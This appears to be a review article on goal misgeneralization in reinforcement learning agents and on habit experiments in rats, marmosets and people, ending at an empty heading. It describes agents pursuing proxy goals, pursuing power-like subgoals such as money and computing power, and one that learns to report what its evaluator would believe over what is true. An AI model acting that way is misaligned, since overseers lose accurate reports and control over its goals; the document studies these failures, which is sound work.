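# Training on environments where a habitual means stops paying off

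## How a means becomes a habit, and what it takes to break the link

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A known weakness of this method is that the agent may keep repeating a behaviour that reliably led to reward in training, even where it no longer does. For example, an agent trained on games where the prize is always at the right may keep running right in games where the prize is elsewhere. One remedy is to include training situations in which the behaviour doesn't reliably lead to reward. Researchers have tried this on game-playing agents and language models, and psychologists have long run related experiments on rats and people.

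### Agents, levels and habits

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most reinforcement learning methods share. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and then observes the next state and the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from one run, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Trainers vary the environment between runs, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls each variant a level, such as a maze with its own walls and prize location.

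The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the far right of the level. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. Getting the coin is therefore the end, because it is what is rewarded. Running right is a means, a behaviour that usually leads to the end.

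Psychologists can test whether an animal performs an action for its result. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) define an action as goal-directed if it responds both to changes in whether it causes the outcome and to changes in how much the outcome is worth. A habit responds to neither. The situation triggers it, and the animal carries it out whether or not it still produces the outcome.

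New actions tend to start out goal-directed and become habits after long training under similar conditions, according to the dual-process theory that *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* summarizes. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a computational explanation of the shift. One control system simulates the consequences of an action before taking it (model-based control). Another keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action has brought in the past (model-free control). The simulation is usable early but noisy, while the running estimate needs a lot of experience before it settles. Whichever is more reliable at the time takes control, so long training favours the running estimate. If the action is pressing a lever, for example, the estimate reflects how rewarding pressing has been, but not why. If pressing stops producing the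 reward, the estimate stays high until new experience lowers it. It is not settled, however, that habits are model-free. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points to newer accounts in which repetition alone builds the habit.

The parallel with artificial agents is loose. The CoinRun agents learned by a model-free method, but the network receives the whole screen as input, including the coin, and could learn to steer towards the coin wherever it lies. The learning method therefore does not determine whether the result behaves like a habit, which depends a good deal on the training levels.

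### Two policies that earn the same

In CoinRun, an agent could follow a "go right" policy, which runs to the end of the level, or a "go to the coin" policy, which locates the coin and runs there. If both policies get past every obstacle and the coin is always at the right end, they make the same moves and earn 10 in every level, ignoring the discount on later rewards. A typical training method makes an action more probable if the return that follows is higher than the agent predicted, and less probable if it is lower. Since the two policies produce identical moves and returns, they lead to identical updates, and training does not push the agent towards one over the other. Even a million more levels of the same kind would not help, because the two policies would behave identically in all of them.

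Now move the coin, in 1 level out of 10, to a spot that "go right" misses. Over ten levels "go right" earns 10 nine times and 0 once, an average of 9. "Go to the coin" still averages 10. The difference is 1 point per level. In general, if α is the share of levels with a moved coin, the difference is 10α:

| Share of levels with a moved coin (α) | Average return, "go right" | Average return, "go to the coin" | Difference |
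|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 50 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A level with a moved coin is a distinguishing level, meaning one where pursuing the wrong goal earns less than pursuing the right one. Regret is how much less a policy earns than the best possible policy. For "go right", regret is 10 in each moved-coin level and 0 in all the others. "Decorrelating training" here means training that deliberately includes distinguishing levels to break the link between a means and reward.

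In practice the signal is weaker than this arithmetic suggests, for two reasons. First, a character that runs right will sometimes bump into the coin by accident. If that happens in half of the moved-coin levels, the difference at α = 1 in 10 shrinks from 1 point to 0.5. (Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.) Second, an agent can only reinforce behaviour it has tried. If it never strays from its run to the right, it earns 0 in every moved-coin level, and its experience contains no better alternative for an update to reinforce. Such alternatives turn up often early in training, when behaviour is still fairly random, but may be rare once the policy is entrenched.

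When the reward does not distinguish between the two policies, Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn, either because it rests on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. Their CoinRun agents mostly ran past the coin once it had moved. "Reach the right end" was a proxy goal, one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of training but not elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations, even though the training reward was correct. An agent that gets stuck or falls into a pit is not an example of this, because it has lost its skills. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that when two goals have the same best policies throughout training, a training method that is indifferent between equally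 capable agents may produce one with the wrong goal.

### Three kinds of link

A means can be tied to reward in different ways, and trainers have to build different levels to break each tie.

In CoinRun, the prize is linked to a place or direction. The same is true in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. This kind of link is the easiest to break, at least in a game, because the trainer only has to move the prize.

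Other links depend on a visible feature. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents took the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had been consistent with either goal, reaching something yellow or reaching a line. To investigate, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, and the agents receive the red, green and blue images separately. Some agents seem to have learned to find the line mainly in the red image and others mainly in the green one. When the test offered a green line and the yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training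 had differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the sequence of levels.

That result makes the remedy harder to apply. A trainer who suspects that an agent is following colour instead of shape can add levels where red lines earn reward and yellow gems do not. But few trainers would suspect that it is following whatever is bright in the green channel, and levels that separate colour from shape may not separate one colour channel from another.

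The third kind of link is to a useful subgoal. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests, in which opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed their reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case. Its agent earned 1 point per apple and lost 1 point per collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points directly but destroyed monsters on contact. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so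 it collected fewer apples.

Subgoals differ from corners and colours because they do help the agent reach its goal. An agent loses nothing by unlearning its habit of going to the corner, which never had anything to do with the cheese, but it needs keys to open chests. If it trained only on levels where keys were useless, it would learn to leave them alone and would then open no chests. It should instead learn to collect keys while there are chests left to open, and then stop. Training therefore needs both levels where keys are useful and levels where they aren't, and the agent has to be able to tell them apart from what it observes. Subgoals are the hardest of the three kinds of means to train for, and they matter most for safety because they include acquiring money, influence and computing power.

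### Habit, or a goal in its own right?

An agent that keeps collecting keys may simply approach any key it sees, regardless of what follows, or it may have come to pursue keys as an end and plan around obstacles to get them. In many levels, both produce the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues avoid having to decide between them by attributing a goal to an agent when its behaviour amounts to performing the corresponding task well. They explicitly do not require any inner representation of the goal.

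Even on that undemanding definition, ordinary behaviour tends to fit several goals. The CoinRun agents might have been heading right, or heading for the wall that always stood behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent ran on through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which fits "move right" and not "go to the wall". But these agents also have a critic, which forecasts future reward and guides the learning of the part that acts, and its forecast was highest just before the wall. So the two parts of the agent had learned different proxies, which nobody could have discovered by watching it play normal levels.

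The permeable wall still doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the right end of the level or just tends to press "right". A level where the only route to the right end starts with a long walk to the left would test this better. An agent pursuing the right end should take the detour, while one that just tends to press "right" should get stuck at the obstacle.

Psychologists face the same ambiguity. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that researchers usually call an action a habit because they find no sensitivity to its outcome, but a confused or forgetful subject would also show none. Turner and Balleine (2023) note in *Stimulus control of habits* that the field has no established positive test for habits, and they propose one for rats. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) found in *The evaluation of devaluation* that apparent habits in people were more common among participants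 for whom the outcome had not really lost its value. Those participants may have been working for something they still wanted.

Whether an agent seeks keys by reflex or because it values them hardly matters in the first round of decorrelating training, since a useless detour for a key lowers reward either way. The difference matters for what may remain after that training. A reflex should not reappear while its trigger is absent, but an agent that still values keys could find another way to get them in a situation the training did not cover.

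### What the remedy assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions that all versions of the remedy rely on in some form. The trainer must be able to train the agent on levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and the reward in those levels must be correct. They do not assume that the trainer knows the proxy goal in advance, since a search procedure might find such levels by itself.

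The first assumption is easy to satisfy in a game with a level editor. Outside games, it depends on the range of situations a simulator can produce. Some situations are hard to stage convincingly, such as one where an AI system really could take control of a large budget. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that other methods may be necessary if every situation available before deployment rewards the proxy and the intended goal alike.

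It is harder to notice when the second assumption fails. If a careless programmer had written the CoinRun reward as "10 points for reaching the right end", it would give correct results as long as the coin was there, but moving the coin would then reinforce the habit of going right. Nobody has checked the reward in rare and unusual situations, which are also where the means stops leading to the end. Friedl and colleagues discuss an example that no amount of care by the programmer could fix. An agent learns to judge whether code is correct, and a human engineer supplies the verdicts. "Report what is correct" and "report what the engineer would believe" call for the same answers except where the engineer is wrong. The cases that distinguish the two goals are therefore exactly the ones with a false reward, and training on them teaches the agent to report what the engineer would believe. Breaking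 that link takes a better evaluator, or a set of problems whose true answers somebody knows in some other way.

### Three questions for the evidence

Even if both assumptions hold, the amount of contrary experience needed to break the link is uncertain. The worked example gives the size of the incentive, 10α, but doesn't show whether a real training process will respond to it. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun levels made a large difference. So small a share may not be enough for other links, or for an agent with an older and stronger habit.

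It is also unclear whether such training removes the habit or only outweighs it. An agent that heads for the coin in every test may have lost its tendency to run right, or may still have it alongside a stronger tendency to approach coins. The habit could also be context-gated, meaning it is suppressed where the training worked against it but still active elsewhere. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then retrained them on another. Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage. This suggests that part of a habit may survive retraining, but it does not test the remedy, because the second-stage mazes in that analysis contained only the new object, so approaching the old one never reduced the agent's reward.

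Trainers can write levels that discourage the means they have thought of, but a capable agent may find others. A fair test of transfer therefore uses a held-out means, which is another route to the same end that the trainers left out of training. For example, they could test whether an agent that has learned from surplus keys to stop collecting keys also stops collecting shields when the monsters are gone. The agent would pass if it had learned to check whether a means still serves its end. If it had learned only about keys, it would fail, and its trainers would need new levels for every means they could name.

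## Contingency degradation experiments in animals and people

Contingency degradation is a laboratory test of whether a subject performs an action because of its results. A psychologist trains an animal or a person to perform an action for a reward, then also gives the reward without the action, often enough that acting no longer makes the reward more likely. A subject who was acting to get the reward should slow down or stop, while one acting out of habit should continue. Psychologists mostly use the procedure to detect habits rather than to break them, but the subject's experience is much the same as in decorrelating training.

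### A worked example

Contingency here is the probability of a reward given the action minus the probability of a reward given no action. In *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*, Biria, Banca and colleagues (2023) used a simple version of the test with 30 healthy volunteers and 31 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people feel driven to repeat actions such as checking or washing. Participants saw an empty vase on a screen and could press the space bar in each one-second trial. A press won 20 pence 60% of the time. In the first three blocks of 120 trials, participants won nothing without pressing, so the contingency was 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. In the fourth block, they also won in 30% of trials without a press, which lowered the contingency to 0.3. In the fifth, they won 60% of the time whether or not they pressed, so the contingency was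 0.

| Chance of reward with a press | Chance of reward without a press | Contingency | Expected rewards per block, always pressing | Expected rewards per block, never pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 72 | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.3 | 72 | 36 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 60% | 90% | −0.3 | 72 | 108 |

The last row uses the probabilities from a different experiment, which Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

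Constant pressing earns 72 rewards in every row. It is still the best policy at a contingency of 0.3, and at 0 it earns as much as doing nothing. Someone who pressed out of habit throughout the vase task would therefore have had no regret in any block, apart from the effort. The habit loses rewards only when the contingency is negative, here 36 per block. So full degradation doesn't create a distinguishing level in the strict sense, because it removes the reason to press without giving a reason to stop.

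Both groups of people in the vase task still pressed significantly less in the degraded blocks, and how much they pressed closely followed how much they thought it helped.

### Omission, extinction and devaluation

An omission procedure does give a reason to stop, because the action cancels a reward that would otherwise have come. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, included two such blocks in a longer task. In one, pressing was never rewarded, while one-second intervals without a press were rewarded 60% of the time, for a contingency of −0.6. Healthy participants pressed in 20% of the intervals, compared with 62% in a block where the contingency was +0.6.

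The same task included extinction, in which neither pressing nor waiting earned money. The contingency is then 0 − 0 = 0, the same as when both pay 60% of the time. But healthy participants pressed in 38% of the seconds during extinction and in only 29% when both paid 60% of the time, so contingency alone can't explain how often they pressed. One plausible reason for the difference is that people earning nothing have little to lose by trying the key now and then, while people receiving free money can see that pressing is unnecessary.

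Outcome devaluation, the other standard test for habits, changes the value of the reward but not the link between action and reward. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early experiment by Adams and Dickinson from 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind for free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused it. When the lever came back, rats pressed less if they had been made ill after eating the pellet they used to earn than if they had been made ill after eating the free one. The rats received no pellets during this final test, so the difference must reflect what they had learned beforehand.

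Contingency degradation is usually a less clean test, because the rewards keep coming and the subject can learn during the test. It also rests on the assumption that a habit depends only on how often a reward follows a press. Free rewards don't change that, as Vaghi and colleagues point out, so the habit should survive. But a simple learner that keeps one running average of reward for pressing and another for waiting would soon value the two equally and lose its preference for pressing, without representing cause and effect. Persistent pressing is therefore some evidence of habit, but a subject that stops hasn't necessarily been planning.

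### Rats and marmosets

In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) trained 57 rats to press a lever for water. Hammond set one probability of reward for seconds with a press and another for seconds without one, so the contingency didn't depend on how fast a rat pressed. When the two probabilities were equal, the rats did not keep up the pressing they had learned before the free water began.

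Perez and Dickinson raise the objection that free rewards take time to consume, and a rat can't press while it is drinking. Balleine and Dickinson avoided this problem in a 1998 experiment by using two foods. Rats learned to press for one of them, with a 1 in 20 chance of food per press. The experimenters then added free food, with the same 1 in 20 chance in each second without a press. Some rats got free portions of the food they were working for, and others got the alternative food. The first group pressed less. Both groups had free food to eat, so the interruption can't explain the difference, and the rats must have been tracking which food their pressing produced.

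Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, adapted this design for marmosets, which are small monkeys, and then interfered with their brains. The animals touched a screen to earn juice. In a degraded session, a marmoset might earn strawberry juice and also get strawberry juice for free. In the comparison session, the free juice was still strawberry but the marmoset earned blackcurrant. The marmosets touched the screen less only when the free juice matched the juice they earned. In the paper's example, the chance of juice was 0.1 for a touch and 0.067 for free juice, so the monkeys were responding to a link that was weakened but not completely broken.

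The researchers then temporarily silenced small brain regions in animals that had already passed the test. When they silenced area 24, part of the anterior cingulate cortex near the front of the brain, the marmosets touched the screen about equally in both kinds of session. Silencing the caudate nucleus, a deeper structure that receives signals from area 24, also removed the difference between sessions. Silencing area 11, in the orbitofrontal cortex, made the difference larger, and silencing three other regions had no effect. The researchers tested each region in only three or four animals.

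Duan and colleagues review earlier experiments that used permanent brain damage. Marmosets with damage to area 32 or area 11 learned the link between action and outcome poorly, and so were insensitive to its degradation. But temporarily silencing area 32 after training made no difference, which suggests that the region helps an animal learn what an action produces but does not help it notice when that changes. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, the lateral orbitofrontal cortex or the posterior dorsomedial striatum are also insensitive to degradation.

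Experiencing free rewards evidently isn't enough by itself to change behavior, since marmosets with area 24 silenced received free juice as before and didn't adjust. "Goal-directed" may also cover more than one ability, because an animal can pass one test for habits and fail the other. In rats, damage to the anterior medial orbitofrontal cortex affects sensitivity to devaluation but not to contingency degradation. Molinero and colleagues cite rat studies with the reverse pattern, in which damage to hippocampal structures removed sensitivity to contingency but not to devaluation.

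### Knowing that the action no longer matters

People can report what they think their actions do, so experimenters can compare belief with behaviour. Vaghi and colleagues did this with 27 people with OCD and 27 healthy people. After each two-minute block, participants rated how far pressing caused or prevented the reward. The patients understood the contingencies as well as the healthy group, but they pressed more at a contingency of 0.3. For example, when pressing was rewarded 60% of the time and waiting 30%, patients pressed in 53% of the seconds and healthy participants in 38%. The researchers concluded that patients' actions did not match what they knew, which fits the common experience in OCD of performing a ritual while recognizing that it is pointless.

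Molinero and colleagues have a strong objection, which is that pressing was free, so the best policy at a contingency of 0.3 was to press every second. At the average rates above, patients would have earned about 55 rewards in the block and healthy participants about 50. Extra pressing where it loses money would be better evidence, but the groups barely differed there. In the two omission blocks, patients pressed in 27% and 21% of the seconds, and healthy participants in 26% and 20%. When the contingency was exactly zero, patients pressed somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Biria and colleagues used a simpler vase task and found no difference in behaviour between people with OCD and healthy volunteers.

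People with OCD may perform actions they know are useless, but these experiments are weak evidence for that, because the extra pressing appeared mainly where pressing was still useful.

### Training that keeps an action sensitive

Most of the evidence on training history comes from outcome devaluation in rats, and the type of reward schedule seems to matter a good deal. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a reward, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed and stays available until the next press, so pressing faster soon stops helping.

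Perez and Dickinson describe a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues in which each rat on a ratio schedule had the same chance of reward per press as a partner on an interval schedule. After devaluation, only the ratio rats pressed less. Matching the rats on rewards per minute instead gave the same result. The ratio rats didn't stop completely, but their pressing fell to about the level of the interval rats. Perez and Dickinson infer that habit and goal-directed control add together, and that devaluation had removed only the goal-directed part.

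Having a choice of actions during training also helps keep behavior sensitive to the value of its outcome. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a sugar solution. These rats pressed less for a food after it was devalued, even when only one lever was present in the test. Devaluation made no difference to the pressing of other rats, which had a single lever on the same kind of schedule and received the second food for free.

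The effect of long training is less consistent. Adams reported in 1982 that rats became insensitive to devaluation with more training, and others have replicated this several times. But Jonkman and colleagues found that rats on an interval schedule remained sensitive throughout 20 sessions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a more extreme case, in which Thrailkill and colleagues used an interval schedule to reward rats for pressing only while a tone was on, for 4, 22 or 66 sessions. Devaluation reduced pressing in all three groups, although a clear trigger and so much repetition might be expected to produce a habit. In people, de Wit and colleagues twice failed to reproduce a 2009 result in which longer training had made participants insensitive to devaluation.

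### The rate-correlation account

Perez and Dickinson propose a single explanation for most of these findings, which is that an animal's goal-directed control depends on how strongly its recent rate of responding has correlated with its recent rate of reward. Suppose a ratio schedule rewards 1 press in 10. Ten presses in 20 seconds then produce 1 pellet, and 20 presses in the same time produce 2. On an interval schedule where a pellet becomes ready every 20 seconds on average, 10 presses and 20 presses both produce roughly 1. An animal whose pace varies will therefore experience a clear correlation on the ratio schedule and hardly any on the interval schedule.

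In their simulations, the animal remembers the last 20 samples of 20 seconds each, with the number of presses and rewards in each sample. It computes the correlation between the two and averages this with its earlier experience to give a goal-directed strength, *g*. A separate habit strength, *h*, goes up after each rewarded press and down, at a slower rate, after each unrewarded one. The tendency to respond depends on the sum

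*I* × *g* + *h*

where *I* is 1 if the animal still wants the reward and 0 if it doesn't. Devaluation sets *I* to 0 and leaves the habit running alone. By the third simulated session *g* was about 0.4 on a ratio schedule and close to zero on the matching interval schedule, which reproduces the 1983 result.

This would also explain the effect of long training. A practised animal presses fast and steadily, so its samples all look alike. When pressing varies little, reward can barely correlate with it, so *g* falls, while *h* has had time to build up. On this view, the habit comes from the monotony that usually accompanies repetition. An animal that moves back and forth between two levers keeps having periods with few presses on one of them, which would preserve the correlation. Free rewards lower *g* because they accumulate in samples where the animal pressed little.

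The equations also imply that free rewards don't directly weaken the habit. *h* changes only when the animal presses, and a rewarded press strengthens it more when *g* is low, because the reward is then more surprising. In this model, the animal presses less after degradation because the goal-directed contribution has shrunk, while the habit remains.

The evidence for the account is mixed. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020) reports that people performed at higher levels on ratio schedules, and performed no differently on two interval schedules with equivalent correlations but different chances of reward. Against the account, *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* cites an experiment by DeRusso and colleagues in which only variable intervals made mice insensitive to devaluation, even though fixed and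 variable intervals have the same overall relationship between pressing and reward. Perez and Dickinson reply that the moment-to-moment relationship differs. On a fixed interval, animals slow down after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, so their pace never becomes steady.

Interval schedules, unlike ratio schedules, also reward pausing. In *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, Pérez, Aitken and colleagues (2018) gave rats an interval schedule adjusted so that pausing had no advantage. In the first phase, those rats pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule, which suggests that pausing explains at least part of the difference in speed. It doesn't explain why a choice of levers keeps rats sensitive to devaluation, since both groups in the lever-choice comparison were on interval schedules.

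### Three days of overtraining in people

If repetition makes habits, people who have practised an action for longer should find it harder to stop when it becomes the worse choice. Molinero and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments. Students earned coins by pressing the key assigned to each shape they saw on a screen. Pressing earned coins 60% of the time, and waiting earned nothing. Over three consecutive days, each student had 24 two-minute training blocks with one shape and 6 with another. On the third day, without warning, waiting earned coins 90% of the time in some blocks, so pressing became a mistake, which it was not in the vase task.

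| Experiment | Students in the analysis | Seconds with a press, overtrained key (training → test) | Seconds with a press, less-trained key (training → test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90% → 38% | 88% → 36% |
| 2 | 57 | 92% → 62% | 88% → 63% |
| 3 | 147 | 91% → 40% | 91% → 38% |

The extra practice made almost no difference. The statistical evidence favoured no effect over the predicted one by about 7 to 1 in the first experiment, about 6 to 1 in the second, and 2.6 to 1 in the third. In the first experiment, the results from each student's first test block alone had shown a hint of the predicted effect. The researchers made the third experiment large enough to check this and registered that comparison in advance. The hint disappeared, with odds of about 4.5 to 1 against an effect.

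Some students kept pressing, but they also tended to rate pressing as more effective, so many of them had probably not noticed the change and were still trying to earn coins. Their persistence is therefore weak evidence that pressing both keys had already become a habit after a few blocks, which would explain why extra training added nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar problem with devaluation, where some apparently habitual participants still wanted the outcome.

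Another reply is that three days of training is too short to form a habit. Molinero and colleagues doubt this, because pressing reached its ceiling after three blocks and other research found that habits grew little between a few days and several weeks of practice. They concede that people vary widely in how much practice they need. Nebe and colleagues earlier trained people for four days and also did not find that they became less sensitive to contingencies with practice, although the contingencies changed so often that participants had reason to stay alert.

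The table also gives some evidence of how far contrary experience carries over. In the first and third experiments, students had already met two blocks of the reversed payoffs on the first day, with a third shape and a different key. The second experiment left these blocks out, and its students pressed far more in the final test, in around 62% of the seconds compared with 36% to 40% in the other two experiments. Four minutes of contrary experience with one key may have taught people to watch for the same change with others. People who train artificial agents on changing payoffs hope for a similar effect. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign students at random between the experiments. The keys were also very similar, and the instructions had told everyone that coins could come without pressing.

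Taken with the rats that stayed sensitive after 66 sessions, these results make it hard to maintain that repetition alone produces habits. Insensitivity can also appear without any difference in repetition. DePoy, Allen and Gourley (2016), in *Adolescent cocaine self-administration induces habit behavior in adulthood*, let adolescent male mice work for sugar solution, with or without cocaine. As adults the mice learned to poke their noses into two holes for food, and the experimenters then degraded the contingency for one hole. Mice that had taken only sugar came to prefer the other hole. Mice whose cocaine use had escalated used both, although they had responded at very similar rates in adolescence. (Among females, it was the mice with a steady intake of cocaine that became insensitive.)

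Repetition may still leave a habit that these experiments don't detect. The students in the overtraining experiments only had to hold back, and they had two minutes in each block to work out that they should. Du and Haith have found that a simple decision about whether to respond stays easy to control even after a lot of practice. Molinero and colleagues contrast their results with those of experiments that put people under time pressure. Hardwick and colleagues trained people extensively on one set of responses and then changed some of them. People made the old response by mistake when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but not when they had longer. Luque and colleagues found that after three days of training, people who had to respond within half a second were slower to switch away from an overtrained response, but not when they had four seconds. In both cases the habit was apparently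 still there, and people overrode it when they had time to think. A low rate of pressing in a degraded block doesn't rule out an underlying habit, and neither does extinction, after which old behaviour often returns.

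## Extinguished habits that return in animals

An action usually declines once it stops earning a reward. The animal may have lost what it learned, or it may have kept the old learning and also learned something new that suppresses the action. These two possibilities look the same as long as nothing else changes. To tell them apart, researchers extinguish the action by withholding its reward until the animal has nearly stopped, then change one thing to see whether the action returns.

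### Four tests for a surviving habit

*Behavioral and Neurobiological Mechanisms of Extinction in Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning* (Todd, Vurbic and Bouton, 2013) lists four ways an extinguished action can return. In renewal, the action returns when the context changes, which for a rat usually means a box with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. In spontaneous recovery, it returns after some time has passed. In reinstatement, it returns after the experimenter gives the animal a few rewards regardless of what it does. In rapid reacquisition, the action is rewarded again, and the animal relearns it faster than an animal learning it for the first time.

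If extinction had erased the habit completely, the action should not return in any of these tests. But a return is harder to interpret when the experimenter supplies rewards. Baker and colleagues found in 1991 that rats show less reinstatement if they first spend time in the box without food, so part of the effect probably comes from a revived expectation of food there. Relearning may be quick simply because the animal already knows the equipment, and it isn't always quick. In 1989, Bouton and Swartzentruber described slow reacquisition after the extinction of fear.

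Spontaneous recovery, the return of an extinguished response after a break, has the longest history. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) describes the classic experiment in which dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome. After extinction and a break of minutes to hours, the sound made them salivate again. Longer breaks produce stronger recovery. Rats have recovered a response even after more than a hundred extinction attempts, although the recovery shrinks with repetition. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that spontaneous recovery is useful in the wild because an exhausted feeding site may fill up again.

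### Pressing again in a different box

The most detailed evidence on lever pressing comes from work on renewal. In *Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior*, Bouton, Todd and colleagues (2011) trained rats to press for food pellets, which became available every 30 seconds on average. In the basic procedure, the rats had five half-hour training sessions and then four sessions in which pressing earned nothing. Finally, each rat spent ten minutes in the extinction box and ten minutes in another box, again without pellets. Each design has a three-letter label, with one letter each for the boxes used in training, extinction and the renewal test.

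| Design | Extinction sessions | Rats that pressed more in the renewal box than in the extinction box |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 4 | 16 of 16 |
| AAB | 4 | 16 of 16 |
| AAB, repeated with new rats | 4 | 13 of 16 |
| AAB, with more extinction | 12 | 14 of 16 |
| ABC | 4 | 15 of 16 |

Leaving the extinction box was apparently enough to bring back some of the rats' pressing. In the AAB design, rats were trained and extinguished in one box, then pressed 67% more when moved to another where pressing had never earned food. In the ABA design, rats pressed more than ten times as much in the old training box as in the extinction box, though they might have done so because they had earned food there.

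A further experiment tested whether the old box excited the rats only because they expected food in it. For every extinction session in box B, some rats also spent four sessions in box A with the lever withdrawn and no food. All 16 of them still pressed more when they returned to A, and about as much as rats without the extra sessions. Yet in the AAB groups, a quarter as many sessions in A with the lever present had greatly reduced pressing there. Seeing that a place no longer offers food doesn't seem to teach a rat that pressing fails there. In *Mechanisms of renewal after the extinction of instrumental behavior*, Todd (2013) still found renewal after balancing the boxes' histories in a different way, by training and extinguishing a second action, such as pulling a chain, in the opposite boxes.

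Tripling the extinction sessions made rats press less in both boxes, but the difference between the boxes did not shrink. Extra sessions in one box therefore weakened the habit but did not make its suppression depend less on that box.

The behaviour can also return in some detail. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats faced a row of levers, and only presses on the middle one were rewarded. Their presses clustered around that lever in training, scattered during extinction, and briefly clustered again when the rats were put back in the training box. When any lever could produce a reward, each rat developed its own pattern, and the renewed patterns matched the originals less closely.

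Renewal in a box other than the training box is less dependable. Three earlier research groups looked for AAB renewal of lever pressing and found none. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* reports similar renewal in all three designs for rats trained to cross a box to avoid something unpleasant. The rats averaged 4.3 crossings outside the extinction context and 3.2 inside it. But *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports reliable ABA renewal, ABC renewal in only some rats, and less responding than before in the AAB test. In that study, a signal predicted alcohol or sugar solution regardless of what the rats did, so the results may not apply to actions.

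"Context" may also include what else the animal is doing. Winterbauer and Bouton rewarded rats for a second action while they extinguished the first. When they stopped rewarding the second action too, the first could return, an effect called resurgence. They suggest this is a form of ABC renewal, in which the period when the second action was rewarded served as the extinction context.

### Does a habit return as a habit?

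Renewed pressing may be habitual, or the rat may press because it wants the food. In *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, Steinfeld (2019) combined renewal with outcome devaluation to distinguish the two. Rats received either moderate or extensive training in box A. The experimenters then devalued the pellets and extinguished pressing in box B. Back in box A, both groups pressed again. Devaluation reduced the renewed pressing of moderately trained rats but not of extensively trained ones, so the extensively trained rats' habit had survived extinction.

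*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes a follow-up with a different outcome in a third box, box C. Extensively trained rats also started pressing again there, but their pressing depended on whether they still wanted the pellets. The habit seems to have been specific to the box where the rats had formed it, while their knowledge that pressing produces food also applied in box C.

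Steinfeld and Bouton (2020), in *Renewal of goal direction with a context change after habit learning*, found the same pattern without any extinction. Rats learned to press a lever for pellets in box A, then practised in box B until pressing became habitual. After the pellets were devalued, the rats pressed out of habit in B, but their pressing was goal-directed again in A and in a box where they had never pressed. So the habit had suppressed goal-directed control without destroying it. This counts against Perez and Dickinson's model, which assumes that forming a habit erases the goal-directed knowledge. However, most of the evidence comes from one laboratory and from rats pressing levers for pellets.

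### How much the animal unlearns

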